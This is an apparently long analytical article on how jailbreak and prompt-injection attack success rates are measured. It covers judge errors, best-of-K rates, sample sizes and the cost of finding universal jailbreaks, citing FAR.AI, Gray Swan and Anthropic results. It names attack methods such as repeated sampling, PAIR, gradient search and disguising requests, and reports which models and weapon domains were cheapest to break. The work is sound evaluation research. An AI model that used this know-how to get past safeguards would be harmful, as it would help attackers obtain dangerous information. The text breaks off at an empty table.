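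Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers whose judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as compliance. Other models rarely responded that way. Judges based on language models may also favour responses written by the same model. In one published comparison, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking.

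False positives matter most when the systems are robust. If attacks on a system really succeed 1% of the time, a judge with a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 2.3% gives an expected ASR of about 3%, and three quarters of the reported successes are false. Judge error alone could then reverse the ranking of two excellent systems. But a robust system produces few apparent successes, so people can read all of them.

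Repeated attempts make false positives even more damaging. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors would wrongly credit the attacker with about 39.5% of the goals after 50 failed attempts at each.

### Correcting the score

If testers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

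*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating prevalence (how common something is) from an imperfect test. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the correction gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.50 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50 for system B, so the false difference disappears.

Testers have to estimate the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using a calibration set, which contains responses that people have labelled and the judge has also scored. These responses should be separate from those in the test, and the uncertainty reported for the final result should include the uncertainty in the error rates.

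The correction fails if the judge can hardly tell successes from failures. An error of one percentage point in the measured ASR changes the corrected rate by 1.7 points when TPR − FPR is 0.6, but by ten points when the difference is 0.1. The formula can give a negative rate if the measured ASR is below the estimated FPR, which may easily happen with a very robust system.

A subtler danger is using one calibration set for every system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this is legitimate only if the judge errs in the same way on each. Suppose a tester pooled the labels for systems A and B and obtained an average TPR of 0.83 and an average FPR of 0.23. The corrected rates would be 38% and 62%, so the correction would have widened a nonexistent difference from 14 points to about 23. This is a strong reason to follow Chouldechova and colleagues' advice to report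 a judge's errors separately for each system and each type of attack.

### Checking FAR.AI's judge

FAR.AI published unusually detailed evidence about its judge, enough to estimate how much the judge's errors matter. Timm and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini score each response from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied with the request, how relevant it was to the attacker's goal, and what share of a checklist of harmful details for that goal it contained. A response counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 on both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on the checklist.

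The checklists came from ten answers that the jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave to each goal, so a correct answer that took a different approach might fail the checklist. This could explain some of the successes that the judge missed.

Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 responses. They had experience attacking models but were not weapons specialists, so they assessed whether a response was specific and usable, but not whether it was correct. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

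The judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones, giving a true positive rate (TPR) of 76.4%. These figures may slightly understate its errors, because they come after a blind review in which people reread only the 84 responses where the judge and the first human label had disagreed. They changed 18 labels to match the judge. They did not reread the responses where the judge and the human had agreed, although both could have been wrong, so the review could only lower the measured error.

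For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI chose 400 responses so that about half were ones the judge had called successes. If the judge called a smaller share of responses successes in the full test, the sample overstates the share of real successes that the judge catches.

The errors could matter most in biology. There the judge missed 20 of 60 real successes, or 33%, and had no false positives among 20 failures. A method that worked on every biology goal would then have an expected score of

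0.67 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 67%.

This is below the 75% that FAR.AI requires before it calls a method a universal jailbreak. A method that succeeded on all 72 biology goals would need the judge to recognise at least 54 of those successes. If the judge missed each one independently with a probability of one third, the method would reach 54 only about one time in twelve.

This calculation is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the share of missed successes runs from 23% to 46%, so a perfect method's expected score could be between 54% and 77%. The judge may also miss fewer successes with some methods than with others. Ten expert-guided methods did pass the bar in biology against Grok 4.3, although luck could explain some of them. The calculation shows that FAR.AI's test could easily overlook a universal jailbreak in biology, but it doesn't show that the test overlooked one.

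Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have missed jailbreaks, but argue that the errors do not affect comparisons between models because the judge's error rates are similar across them. The evidence partly supports this argument. The judge missed 24.7% of successful attacks against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% against Grok 4.3, so there is no sign that it favoured either model.

In the final human labels, none of the 100 randomly chosen responses from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a successful attack. That is reassuring, but it meant nobody could measure what share of successful attacks the judge missed on these two models. The first human labels had counted five of the GPT-5.5 responses as successes, all of which the judge had missed, but a second reading reversed all five. The sample did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI tested later.

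Judge error probably doesn't change the overall ranking. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks against each of the two weaker models and none against the two stronger ones, and judge error would have to be extremely uneven across models to produce that gap. This argument is less convincing for biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak against any of the four models. A judge that misses a third of successful attacks could make the models appear equally resistant when they aren't.

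### Whether a success helps the attacker

Correctly judging that a chatbot complied does not establish that its answer is useful. Timm and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the responses they counted. A model might answer a jailbroken request with confident nonsense, because the disguise that gets the request past its safeguards also makes the request harder to understand.

Nikolić and colleagues named this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. To avoid having to judge dangerous answers, they used harmless questions with known answers, mainly in mathematics and biology. They instructed or trained models to refuse these questions, jailbroke the models, and marked the answers. They also reworded school mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered refusals from a model's existing safety training. The tax is

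(B − J)/B,

where B is the share of questions that the model answers correctly before it learns to refuse them, and J is the share of correct answers when a jailbreak gets a reply. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%.

Across eight jailbreaks, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. In one reworded problem about smugglers' pay, the jailbroken model explained its reasoning in detail but answered 7 kilograms instead of the correct 20. A judge that checked only for compliance would count this as a success. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how useful the answers were, so an attack with a higher ASR could give the attacker fewer correct answers.

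They also found, mainly from three sizes of Llama 3.1, that the tax was no lower for larger models. Newer evidence suggests that it is lower for more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on harmless science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its maximum reasoning setting. The most effective attack against Anthropic's filters reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by 2%.

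One reason is that many of the jailbreaks encoded the request, and the weaker models often failed to decipher it. Some of the tax remains. It was generally higher on questions that required more reasoning, and in a preliminary test of a longer agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average.

Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic and studied only its models. They assumed that jailbreaks reduce a model's capability about as much on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and most of their jailbreaks do not get past the filters on Anthropic's current products. Still, their advice that developers not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable goes against their employer's interest. Timm and colleagues cite their findings to defend their own decision not to measure accuracy.

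A tax that shrinks for stronger models matters when a buyer or regulator compares models of different ability. Suppose attackers get answers to 20% of their questions from both a weak model and a strong one. Without a jailbreak, the weak model would answer 50% of the questions correctly and the strong one 80%. If the tax is 33% for the weak model and 8% for the strong one, the attackers get correct answers to about 7% of their questions from the weak model and 15% from the strong one. The strong model therefore gives attackers about twice as many correct answers, even though both models have the same ASR.

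Accuracy is the wrong test for some other harms, because a threatening letter or a racist post can do damage without containing any correct facts. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend defining success separately for each kind of harm. For weapons, a judge should look for correct and usable information, but for harassment it may be enough that the system wrote the message.

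## Turning outcomes into comparable rates

After the judge labels each attempt a success or a failure, testers combine the labels into a rate. They can do this in several ways, and the same system can look highly resistant to attack under one and highly vulnerable under another.

The one-shot rate is the attack success rate (ASR) when each goal gets a single attempt. The best-of-K rate is the ASR when each goal gets up to K attempts and counts as achieved if any succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the term "attack success rate" misleading because both rates are shares of goals, not of attacks.

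Some testers also report the share of all attempts that succeeded. This share is a good estimate of the one-shot rate if every goal gets the same number of attempts and the attacker doesn't learn from them. It can be a very bad estimate if testers stop working on a goal after their first success. Suppose attempts always succeed on 5 of 100 goals and never on the other 95, and testers make at most 50 attempts per goal. They make one attempt at each of the first 5 goals and 50 at each of the other 95. Only 5 of their 4,755 attempts succeed, or about 0.1%, although the one-shot rate is 5%.

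### From one attempt to many

Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If p is 1%, as in an example from Nguyen and colleagues, an attacker who makes 90 attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance is higher only because the attacker makes more attempts, since the system's resistance and the attacker's skill haven't changed.

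Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it on another try. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B once each, without a jailbreak, and none succeeded. They then sent each request 100 times, using the default randomness of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. According to the rubric judge, half of the requests succeeded at least once. One of the researchers read the responses and put the figure at about 42%, though without a formal definition of success.

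### What an average hides

The formula describes a single goal. Applying it to a whole test assumes that every goal is equally easy to achieve, which is rarely true. For example, two systems can both have a one-shot rate of 5%. On system A, attempts at every goal succeed 5% of the time. On system B, attempts at 5% of the goals always succeed, and attempts at the rest never do.

| Attempts per goal | System A | System B |
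|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |

A patient attacker can get almost anything from system A. On system B, attackers can't achieve most goals, and the developer can concentrate on blocking the few they can. But an attacker who wants one of those few will get it immediately.

If pᵢ is the probability of success on goal i, the expected best-of-K rate over n goals is

(1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K].

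For a given one-shot rate, the share of goals achieved over repeated attempts is highest when all the goals have equal odds. Unequal odds lower it because many of the extra attempts go to goals the attacker has already achieved or is very unlikely to achieve. Putting an average p into the simple formula therefore gives an upper limit if the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed that limit because the odds improve from one attempt to the next.

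Chouldechova and colleagues found a real case of equal averages and unequal best-of-K rates. They sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models under 49 settings, which varied how the models chose their words, and collected 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is), but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. As temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never succeeded did so occasionally. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average but not in the best-of-49 rate, because even a small chance of success adds up over 49 attempts.

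### Claude Opus 4.5 and a later model

In Gray Swan's tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Anthropic published these results in the model's system card, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also reports them. The benchmark uses attacks from Gray Swan's agent contest and covers more than coding, although VentureBeat labels the 4.7% a coding result. The rise from 4.7% to 63.0% therefore came from trying more existing attacks, not from an attacker adapting to Opus 4.5.

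If every goal had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, a success rate of 4.7% on one attempt would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The prediction for ten attempts is fairly close, but the one for a hundred is much too high.

A simple mixture fits better. If each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time on 63% of the goals and never on the other 37%, the formula gives 4.7%, 34% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. The fit doesn't prove that 37% of the goals were safe. If attacks on those goals succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, the overall rate after 100 attempts would be only 0.4 percentage points higher, but the rate after 10,000 would be about 86%. A curve that stops at 100 attempts therefore can't be used to predict the result of a much longer attack.

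The card does contain a coding test, which used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adapts to its target. Shade succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 0.7% of cases with one attempt and 17.5% with 200. When the model used extended thinking (more reasoning before it acts), the rates were 0.3% and 10.0%. If every attempt had the same independent 0.7% chance of success, Shade would have succeeded in about 75% of cases with 200 attempts.

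Two success rates from tests that allow 100 attempts can measure different things. In a separate browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported that 1.4% of individual attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with its newest safeguards. That rate can't be compared with the 63.0%, which is the chance that at least one attack succeeds.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that includes results from Gray Swan's newer prompt injection benchmark. The benchmark's 1,804 attacks and 37 scenarios also come from contests. The table compares the reported rates with the rates expected under equal odds (in brackets).

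| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% (38%) | 63.0% at 100 (99%) |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.4% | 3.6% (3.9%) | 4.8% at 15 (5.8%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1, newer benchmark | 0.1% | 0.7% (0.7%) | 1.0% at 15 (1.0%) |

For Fable 5.1, the predictions use the unrounded rate of five successes in 7,124 attempts. They match the reported rates, but this is weak evidence that all the goals had equal odds of success. With so few successes, the rate is still growing almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so any differences in odds between goals would be hard to detect.

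Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7% and Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1% do not show that Fable 5.1 is 47 times as robust, because the attacks and scenarios differed and the newer test stopped at 15 attempts. Filters also passed 23% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Comparisons within the newer benchmark are safer. The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was short-lived, since *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November.

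### Two comparisons with unequal attempts

Researchers sometimes compare a one-shot rate with a best-of-K rate without noticing. Chouldechova and colleagues describe how Huang and colleagues tested their own jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, against the established Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack. On Llama 2 13B, the reported rates were 89% for the new attack and 31% for the old one.

Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings and collected eight responses under each, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, which went to the judge. Greedy Coordinate Gradient instead searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Huang and colleagues ran this search for 500 steps but collected only one response, to the request with the final string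 added.

The comparison was therefore between one response and the best of 392. A goal with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have tried 392 of the 500 strings that the older attack had produced along the way. In their experiment with the two Llama 2 models, changing the settings hardly raised the one-shot rate, so most of the apparent advantage came from repetition.

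They also tested how often repetition alone succeeds by sending each of the 160 prompts by Chu and colleagues to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature. Many of these prompts were not really harmful. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues had tried on that model reached 88%, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Anyone who reports a best-of-K rate for a new attack should first show that it beats sending the same prompt K times.

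Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how they searched. Both targeted Vicuna 7B with the same 50 requests. DeepInception, which wraps a request in a science-fiction story, got one response per request and succeeded 32% of the time. The other attack, which repeatedly rewrites the request, ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each. It could therefore draw up to 25 responses per request, and it succeeded 64% of the time.

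The researchers then allowed each attack at most five responses. This limited the rewriting attack, which had led DeepInception by 32 percentage points, to a single search. Its rate fell to 16%, while DeepInception's rose to 66%.

The reversal isn't due only to the number of responses. The rewriting attack also lost four of its five starting points, and each of its revisions depends on earlier results. Equal numbers of responses also didn't mean equal work, because this attack uses the model to rewrite requests and check for refusals as well. Nguyen and colleagues ran each version only once and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. Their results do show that neither ranking can be quoted without the search settings that produced it.

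The two cases concern rankings of attacks, but rankings of systems based on developers' own figures have the same problem. Converting a one-shot rate into a best-of-100 rate requires the chance of success for each goal, which a published average doesn't give. Testers who keep the result of each attempt can calculate both rates later.

### How much a small sample can show

An ASR is estimated from a sample, so it is uncertain even if the test is otherwise perfect. Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. If the true success rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^300, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below roughly 1%, but not that it is zero. When all n attempts fail, the 95% upper limit is approximately 3/n.

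Comparing two systems takes more data. Suppose that attacks achieve 2% of goals on one system and 5% on the other. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists. The approximate number of goals needed for each system is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

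where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.05, n is roughly 585. If both systems face the same goals, testers can compare the results goal by goal, which usually takes fewer.

Many published tests are far smaller. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 system card reports Shade's results on 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. By the same formula, 40 scenarios per system are enough to distinguish a 50% rate from a 20% rate, but not from a 30% rate.

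Small samples can produce misleading rates. Anthropic reported that Shade, given 200 attempts per scenario against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in computer use, succeeded in 85.7% of scenarios without extra safeguards and 92.9% with them. These rates correspond to 12 and 13 scenarios out of 14, so a single scenario makes the safeguards look harmful. With one attempt per scenario, the safeguards appeared to help, lowering the success rate from 14.2% to 9.1%.

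### Why repeated attempts are weaker evidence

Testers can easily reach a large number of attempts by attacking a few goals many times. For example, five attempts at each of sixty goals make 300 attempts. But attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, so five of them provide less information than one attempt at each of five different goals.

Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1 shows how strong this effect can be. The test had 110 scenarios with ten attempts in each. Without the extra safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, or 2.64%. All 29 successes came from ten scenarios, whereas they would have been spread across about 26 if every scenario had been equally vulnerable.

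Treating the 1,100 attempts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7% to 3.6%. Allowing for clustering widens the interval to about 1.1% to 4.2%, even if the successes were spread as evenly as possible over the ten scenarios. In that case, the test was about as informative as 400 independent attempts.

The problem is worse when no attack succeeds. With auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, all 1,100 attempts failed. The 3/n approximation gives an upper limit on the success rate of 0.27% if n is the number of attempts, but 2.7% if n is the number of scenarios. A buyer who wants to know how many new scenarios might be vulnerable should use the 2.7%, because the test covered only 110 scenarios. Even that figure assumes that the new scenarios resemble the tested ones.

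In computer use, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 (0.07%) and five of 2,800 against Opus 5 (0.18%). Anthropic rightly calls the difference indistinguishable from noise, even though the second rate is more than twice the first. If the two models were equally robust, a split at least as uneven as two to five would occur about 45% of the time, and more often if the successes tended to cluster.

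### Errors that a larger sample cannot fix

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for error from a weak attacker, unsuitable goals, wrong settings or a judge that errs in one direction.

Anthropic ran two versions of the Shade attacker against Fable 5.1 on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. The older version succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, with a margin of error below one percentage point if the 8,000 attempts are treated as independent. The newer version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.87%. A reader could not have inferred this higher rate from any interval around the 9.26%, because that figure measured only how well the model resisted the older attacker.

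The 9.26% mostly reflects Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.1, because filters sent the older model 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests in that test and 2,826 in the test with the stronger attacker, and none led to a successful attack. The rule for zero successes would put the upper limit in the stronger-attacker test near 0.1%. However, the filters determined which requests Fable 5.1 received, and they may have diverted the attacks most likely to work.

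An interval also doesn't reveal mistakes in the settings. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled as tests without thinking in earlier system cards had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. More attempts would have narrowed the interval, but the rate would still have been for the model with thinking.

### Curves, averages and the worst domain

When attackers can keep trying, testers should report a curve of the success rate against the number of attempts, because the ranking of systems may depend on how many attempts are allowed. Suppose each attempt on system C has a 1% chance of success, whatever the goal, while on system B 5% of goals always succeed and the rest never do. With one attempt per goal, system C looks safer, at 1% against 5%. The curves cross between five and six attempts, and after 50 the rates are 39% for system C and 5% for system B. Nguyen and colleagues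 recommend such curves, and testers can also draw them against the computing power spent.

A curve also shows whether a safeguard prevents attacks or delays them. In the tests with the stronger version of Shade, Anthropic added probes that look for planted instructions in what the model reads. The probes cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but Shade broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts with or without them. The delay is useful if someone notices the failed attempts. Anthropic argues that repetition makes detection more likely, and that real attackers seldom have 200 tries at a system they know this well.

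A single number is enough when something outside the test limits how many attempts an attacker gets. If a bank's assistant locks an account after three suspicious messages, and customers cannot easily open another, the relevant number is the best-of-three rate.

Averaging over domains can hide a serious weakness. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, never succeeded in a coding environment in 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking, the attack success rate without safeguards was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200. Averaging the 0% for coding with the 78.6% for computer use gives about 39%, which is too high for the first and too low for the second.

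The worst domain's rate is the right figure to compare when an attacker can choose which domain to attack, or when a failure in one domain would be much more harmful than in the others. But the highest of several uncertain rates tends to be too high. If a test has five domains of 40 goals each, and the true rate is 5% in all of them, the highest measured rate will average about 9%. Testers should retest the worst domain with new goals before comparing systems on its rate.

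An average is suitable when its weights match how the system will be used and attackers cannot change them. At 15 attempts, Fable 5.1's overall rate on the newer Gray Swan benchmark was 1.0%, but its rate was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with ordinary software tools. A company whose agent works only through the screen should plan for 4.1%. If another company's agent uses the screen for a tenth of its tasks and ordinary tools for the rest, and attackers cannot steer it from one to the other, the weighted average is about 0.4%.

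## Measuring what it costs to break a system

A success rate counts all attempts equally, even though pasting a message from an internet forum takes seconds and some automated attacks need a lot of computation for every new message. It also can't distinguish between systems that attackers always break eventually. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak (one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain) for every system they tried.

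Computer security has long measured the effort an attacker must spend to break a system, called the work factor. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply this measure to language models. They imagine asking two models to defame a public figure. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times, then complies on the tenth. If the attacker may try ten times, both models have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, but breaking the second took ten times the effort. In their view, it is enough for defenders to make attacks take more effort than the results are worth, even if attacks remain possible.

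Testers have published this effort in three units: money, computing and expert time.

### FAR.AI's search

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard (July 2026) measures the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The search began with 1,500 combinations of known techniques. FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500, leaving out techniques that seldom work. Both sets covered 23 core strategies about evenly, so the expert could not simply refine one favourite strategy.

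Trying every combination on all 360 goals against four models would have taken more than two million attempts. Timm and colleagues therefore tested in three stages and dropped weak attacks early. An attack had to pass separately for each model and domain:

| Stage | Goals in the domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 72 | 54 |

The last row uses the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. An attack that works on 75% of goals passes the first stage about 97% of the time, and one that works on 25% passes about 11%. Testing eight goals therefore discards most weak attacks and few strong ones.

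| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

The expert's attacks worked far more often than the random ones, with success rates of 77% versus 6.3% on Grok 4.5 and 46% versus 1.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They were also more likely to work in three or more domains, whereas most of the successful random attacks worked in only one. But both searches did best on the same models and domains (a rank correlation of 0.93), which suggests that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new ones.

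Neither search found a universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, although FAR.AI's judge missed many successes there. Grok 4.3 had ten in biology and Grok 4.5 had none, but Grok 4.5 had at least about as many as its predecessor in each of the other four domains. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*), FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, offers the explanation that developers began with biology and that safeguards take about a year of refinement before they work well.

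Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, also withstood every attack. The results above date from June and July 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. FAR.AI intends to test each major new model.

If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, we can say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.3% of all possible attacks would work. But there are more than 100 million possible combinations, so as many as 300,000 working attacks could remain.

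### From counts to dollars

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on each model by the number of jailbreaks it found. They imply that the random search cost roughly $3,700 in total for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each average is a reasonable estimate of what someone searching at random would spend to find a first jailbreak. About one in 16 random attacks worked on Grok 4.5, and each attack cost about $3.65 to test.

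The price of breaking a model depends on more than its resistance to attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 4.8 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had only 3.5 times as many working attacks. The rest of the gap comes from what FAR.AI paid to test each model. A developer could make its model more expensive to break by charging customers more per word, without improving its safeguards.

In FAR.AI's full results for Grok 4.5, $58 buys an attack that meets the leaderboard's threshold in at least one domain, and no attack met it in biology. These results do not support the launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which states that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from the model in every domain.

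Timm and colleagues consider the average too simple, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and many of those found are variations on one idea. They therefore work out a second price for each domain. Their imagined attacker takes the candidate attacks in random order and tries each on eight goals. If at least four succeed, the attacker tests the candidate on 103 goals in all to confirm that it is universal, and stops at the first that passes. Slightly simplified, the expected cost is

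cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N/W) × R.

Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the average chance that a candidate passes the eight-goal screen. The bracket is therefore the average number of attempts per candidate. N is the number of candidates, and W is the number expected to pass both the screen and the confirmation, so N/W is the number of candidates the attacker has to work through. R corrects for redundancy.

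The sample size of 103 comes from a power calculation like the one for comparing two systems. It is the smallest sample that gives an 80% chance of confirming an attack whose true success rate is 85% and at most a 5% chance of confirming one whose true success rate is 75%.

Suppose an attempt costs two cents, 5% of 1,000 candidates pass the screen, 20 would pass both tests, and R is 2. The attacker makes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per candidate and tests 50 candidates, so the cost is $0.02 × 12.75 × 50 × 2 = $25.50. Without the screen, every candidate would take 103 attempts and the cost would be $206.

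### The correction for redundant jailbreaks

To calculate R, Timm and colleagues measure how far each pair of jailbreaks overlaps. The overlap is the number of techniques they share, divided by the number of different techniques in the pair, after leaving out any that every candidate uses. If ten equally good jailbreaks have nothing in common, R is 1. If all ten use identical techniques, R is 10, because the attacker has really found one jailbreak ten times. For n equally good jailbreaks that all overlap to the same degree ρ,

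R = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ.

Ten jailbreaks with an overlap of 20% therefore give R = 2.8, and the estimated cost nearly triples.

This correction is hard to justify in an estimate of the attacker's effort. When an attacker picks candidates at random, the chance that the next one works depends on how many work, not on how alike they are. If a model is so weak that all 1,000 candidates succeed, and each pair overlaps by 20%, then N/W is 1 but R is about 201. By the formula, the attacker would try about 200 candidates before finding one that works, when in fact the first would work. R is more useful as a guide to how many separate weaknesses the developer has to fix.

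The formula gives these prices:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

Of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 failed, cyber is the most expensive to break after the redundancy correction, but the cheapest by the simple average, at $24. The correction may explain the difference, since it raises the price most where many similar attacks work. The two methods therefore disagree about which domain Grok 4.5 defends worst.

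### When the search finds nothing

If no candidate works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then replace W with 3, using the rule of three, which sets an upper limit on a success rate after a run of failures. With 1,000 candidates, the attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. The researchers describe the resulting $14,200 as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists.

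That wording is too strong, because the rule limits the average effort an attack takes, not the effort a particular attacker needs. If 0.3% of candidates work, someone who tries only 33 of them has about a 10% chance of finding one that works.

The $14,200 bound is puzzling because it is the same for all four models, even though their developers charge different prices. It is also the same for an attacker who skips the screen and tests every candidate 103 times. If almost nothing passes the screen for a given model, screening should cut the attempts per candidate from 103 to about eight, which would reduce the bound to roughly a thirteenth.

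FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking these models varies more than a hundredfold depends on the $14,200 figure, which is about 245 times Grok 4.5's $58 and 51 times Gemini 3.1 Pro's $278. The counts of 63, 18, zero and zero are better evidence that the models differ, because they don't depend on a price formula.

The sensitivity analysis also favours reading the prices as relative. Timm and colleagues changed one setting at a time and took each model's median price over the five domains. These are some of the results:

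| Goals in the screen | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $925 | $3,300 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 |
| 8 (the setting used) | $164 | $393 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 |

The dollar figures changed severalfold, but Gemini 3.1 Pro always cost about two to four times as much to break as Grok 4.5. Changing the pass mark for the screen, the 75% bar or the strictness of the confirmation did not change the order of the models either. However, the analysis varied only the formula's settings and kept the same attacks and judge.

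### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A language model takes about two operations per parameter to process each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs, for 250 tokens. This number does not change with the hardware or with what a company charges, as a price in dollars would.

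They tested three kinds of attack on ten small open-weight models, using 200 harmful requests and up to ten steps per request. The simplest attack disguises the request in one of eight ways, picked at random. In the second, called PAIR, another language model rewrites the request after each refusal. The third, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, tests 128 candidate strings of added characters at every step.

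For each model and attack, they plotted the share of requests that had succeeded against the average computing spent per request. This is a risk-compute curve. The point where it reaches 50% gives a single figure for comparison:

| Model | Disguises | PAIR | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
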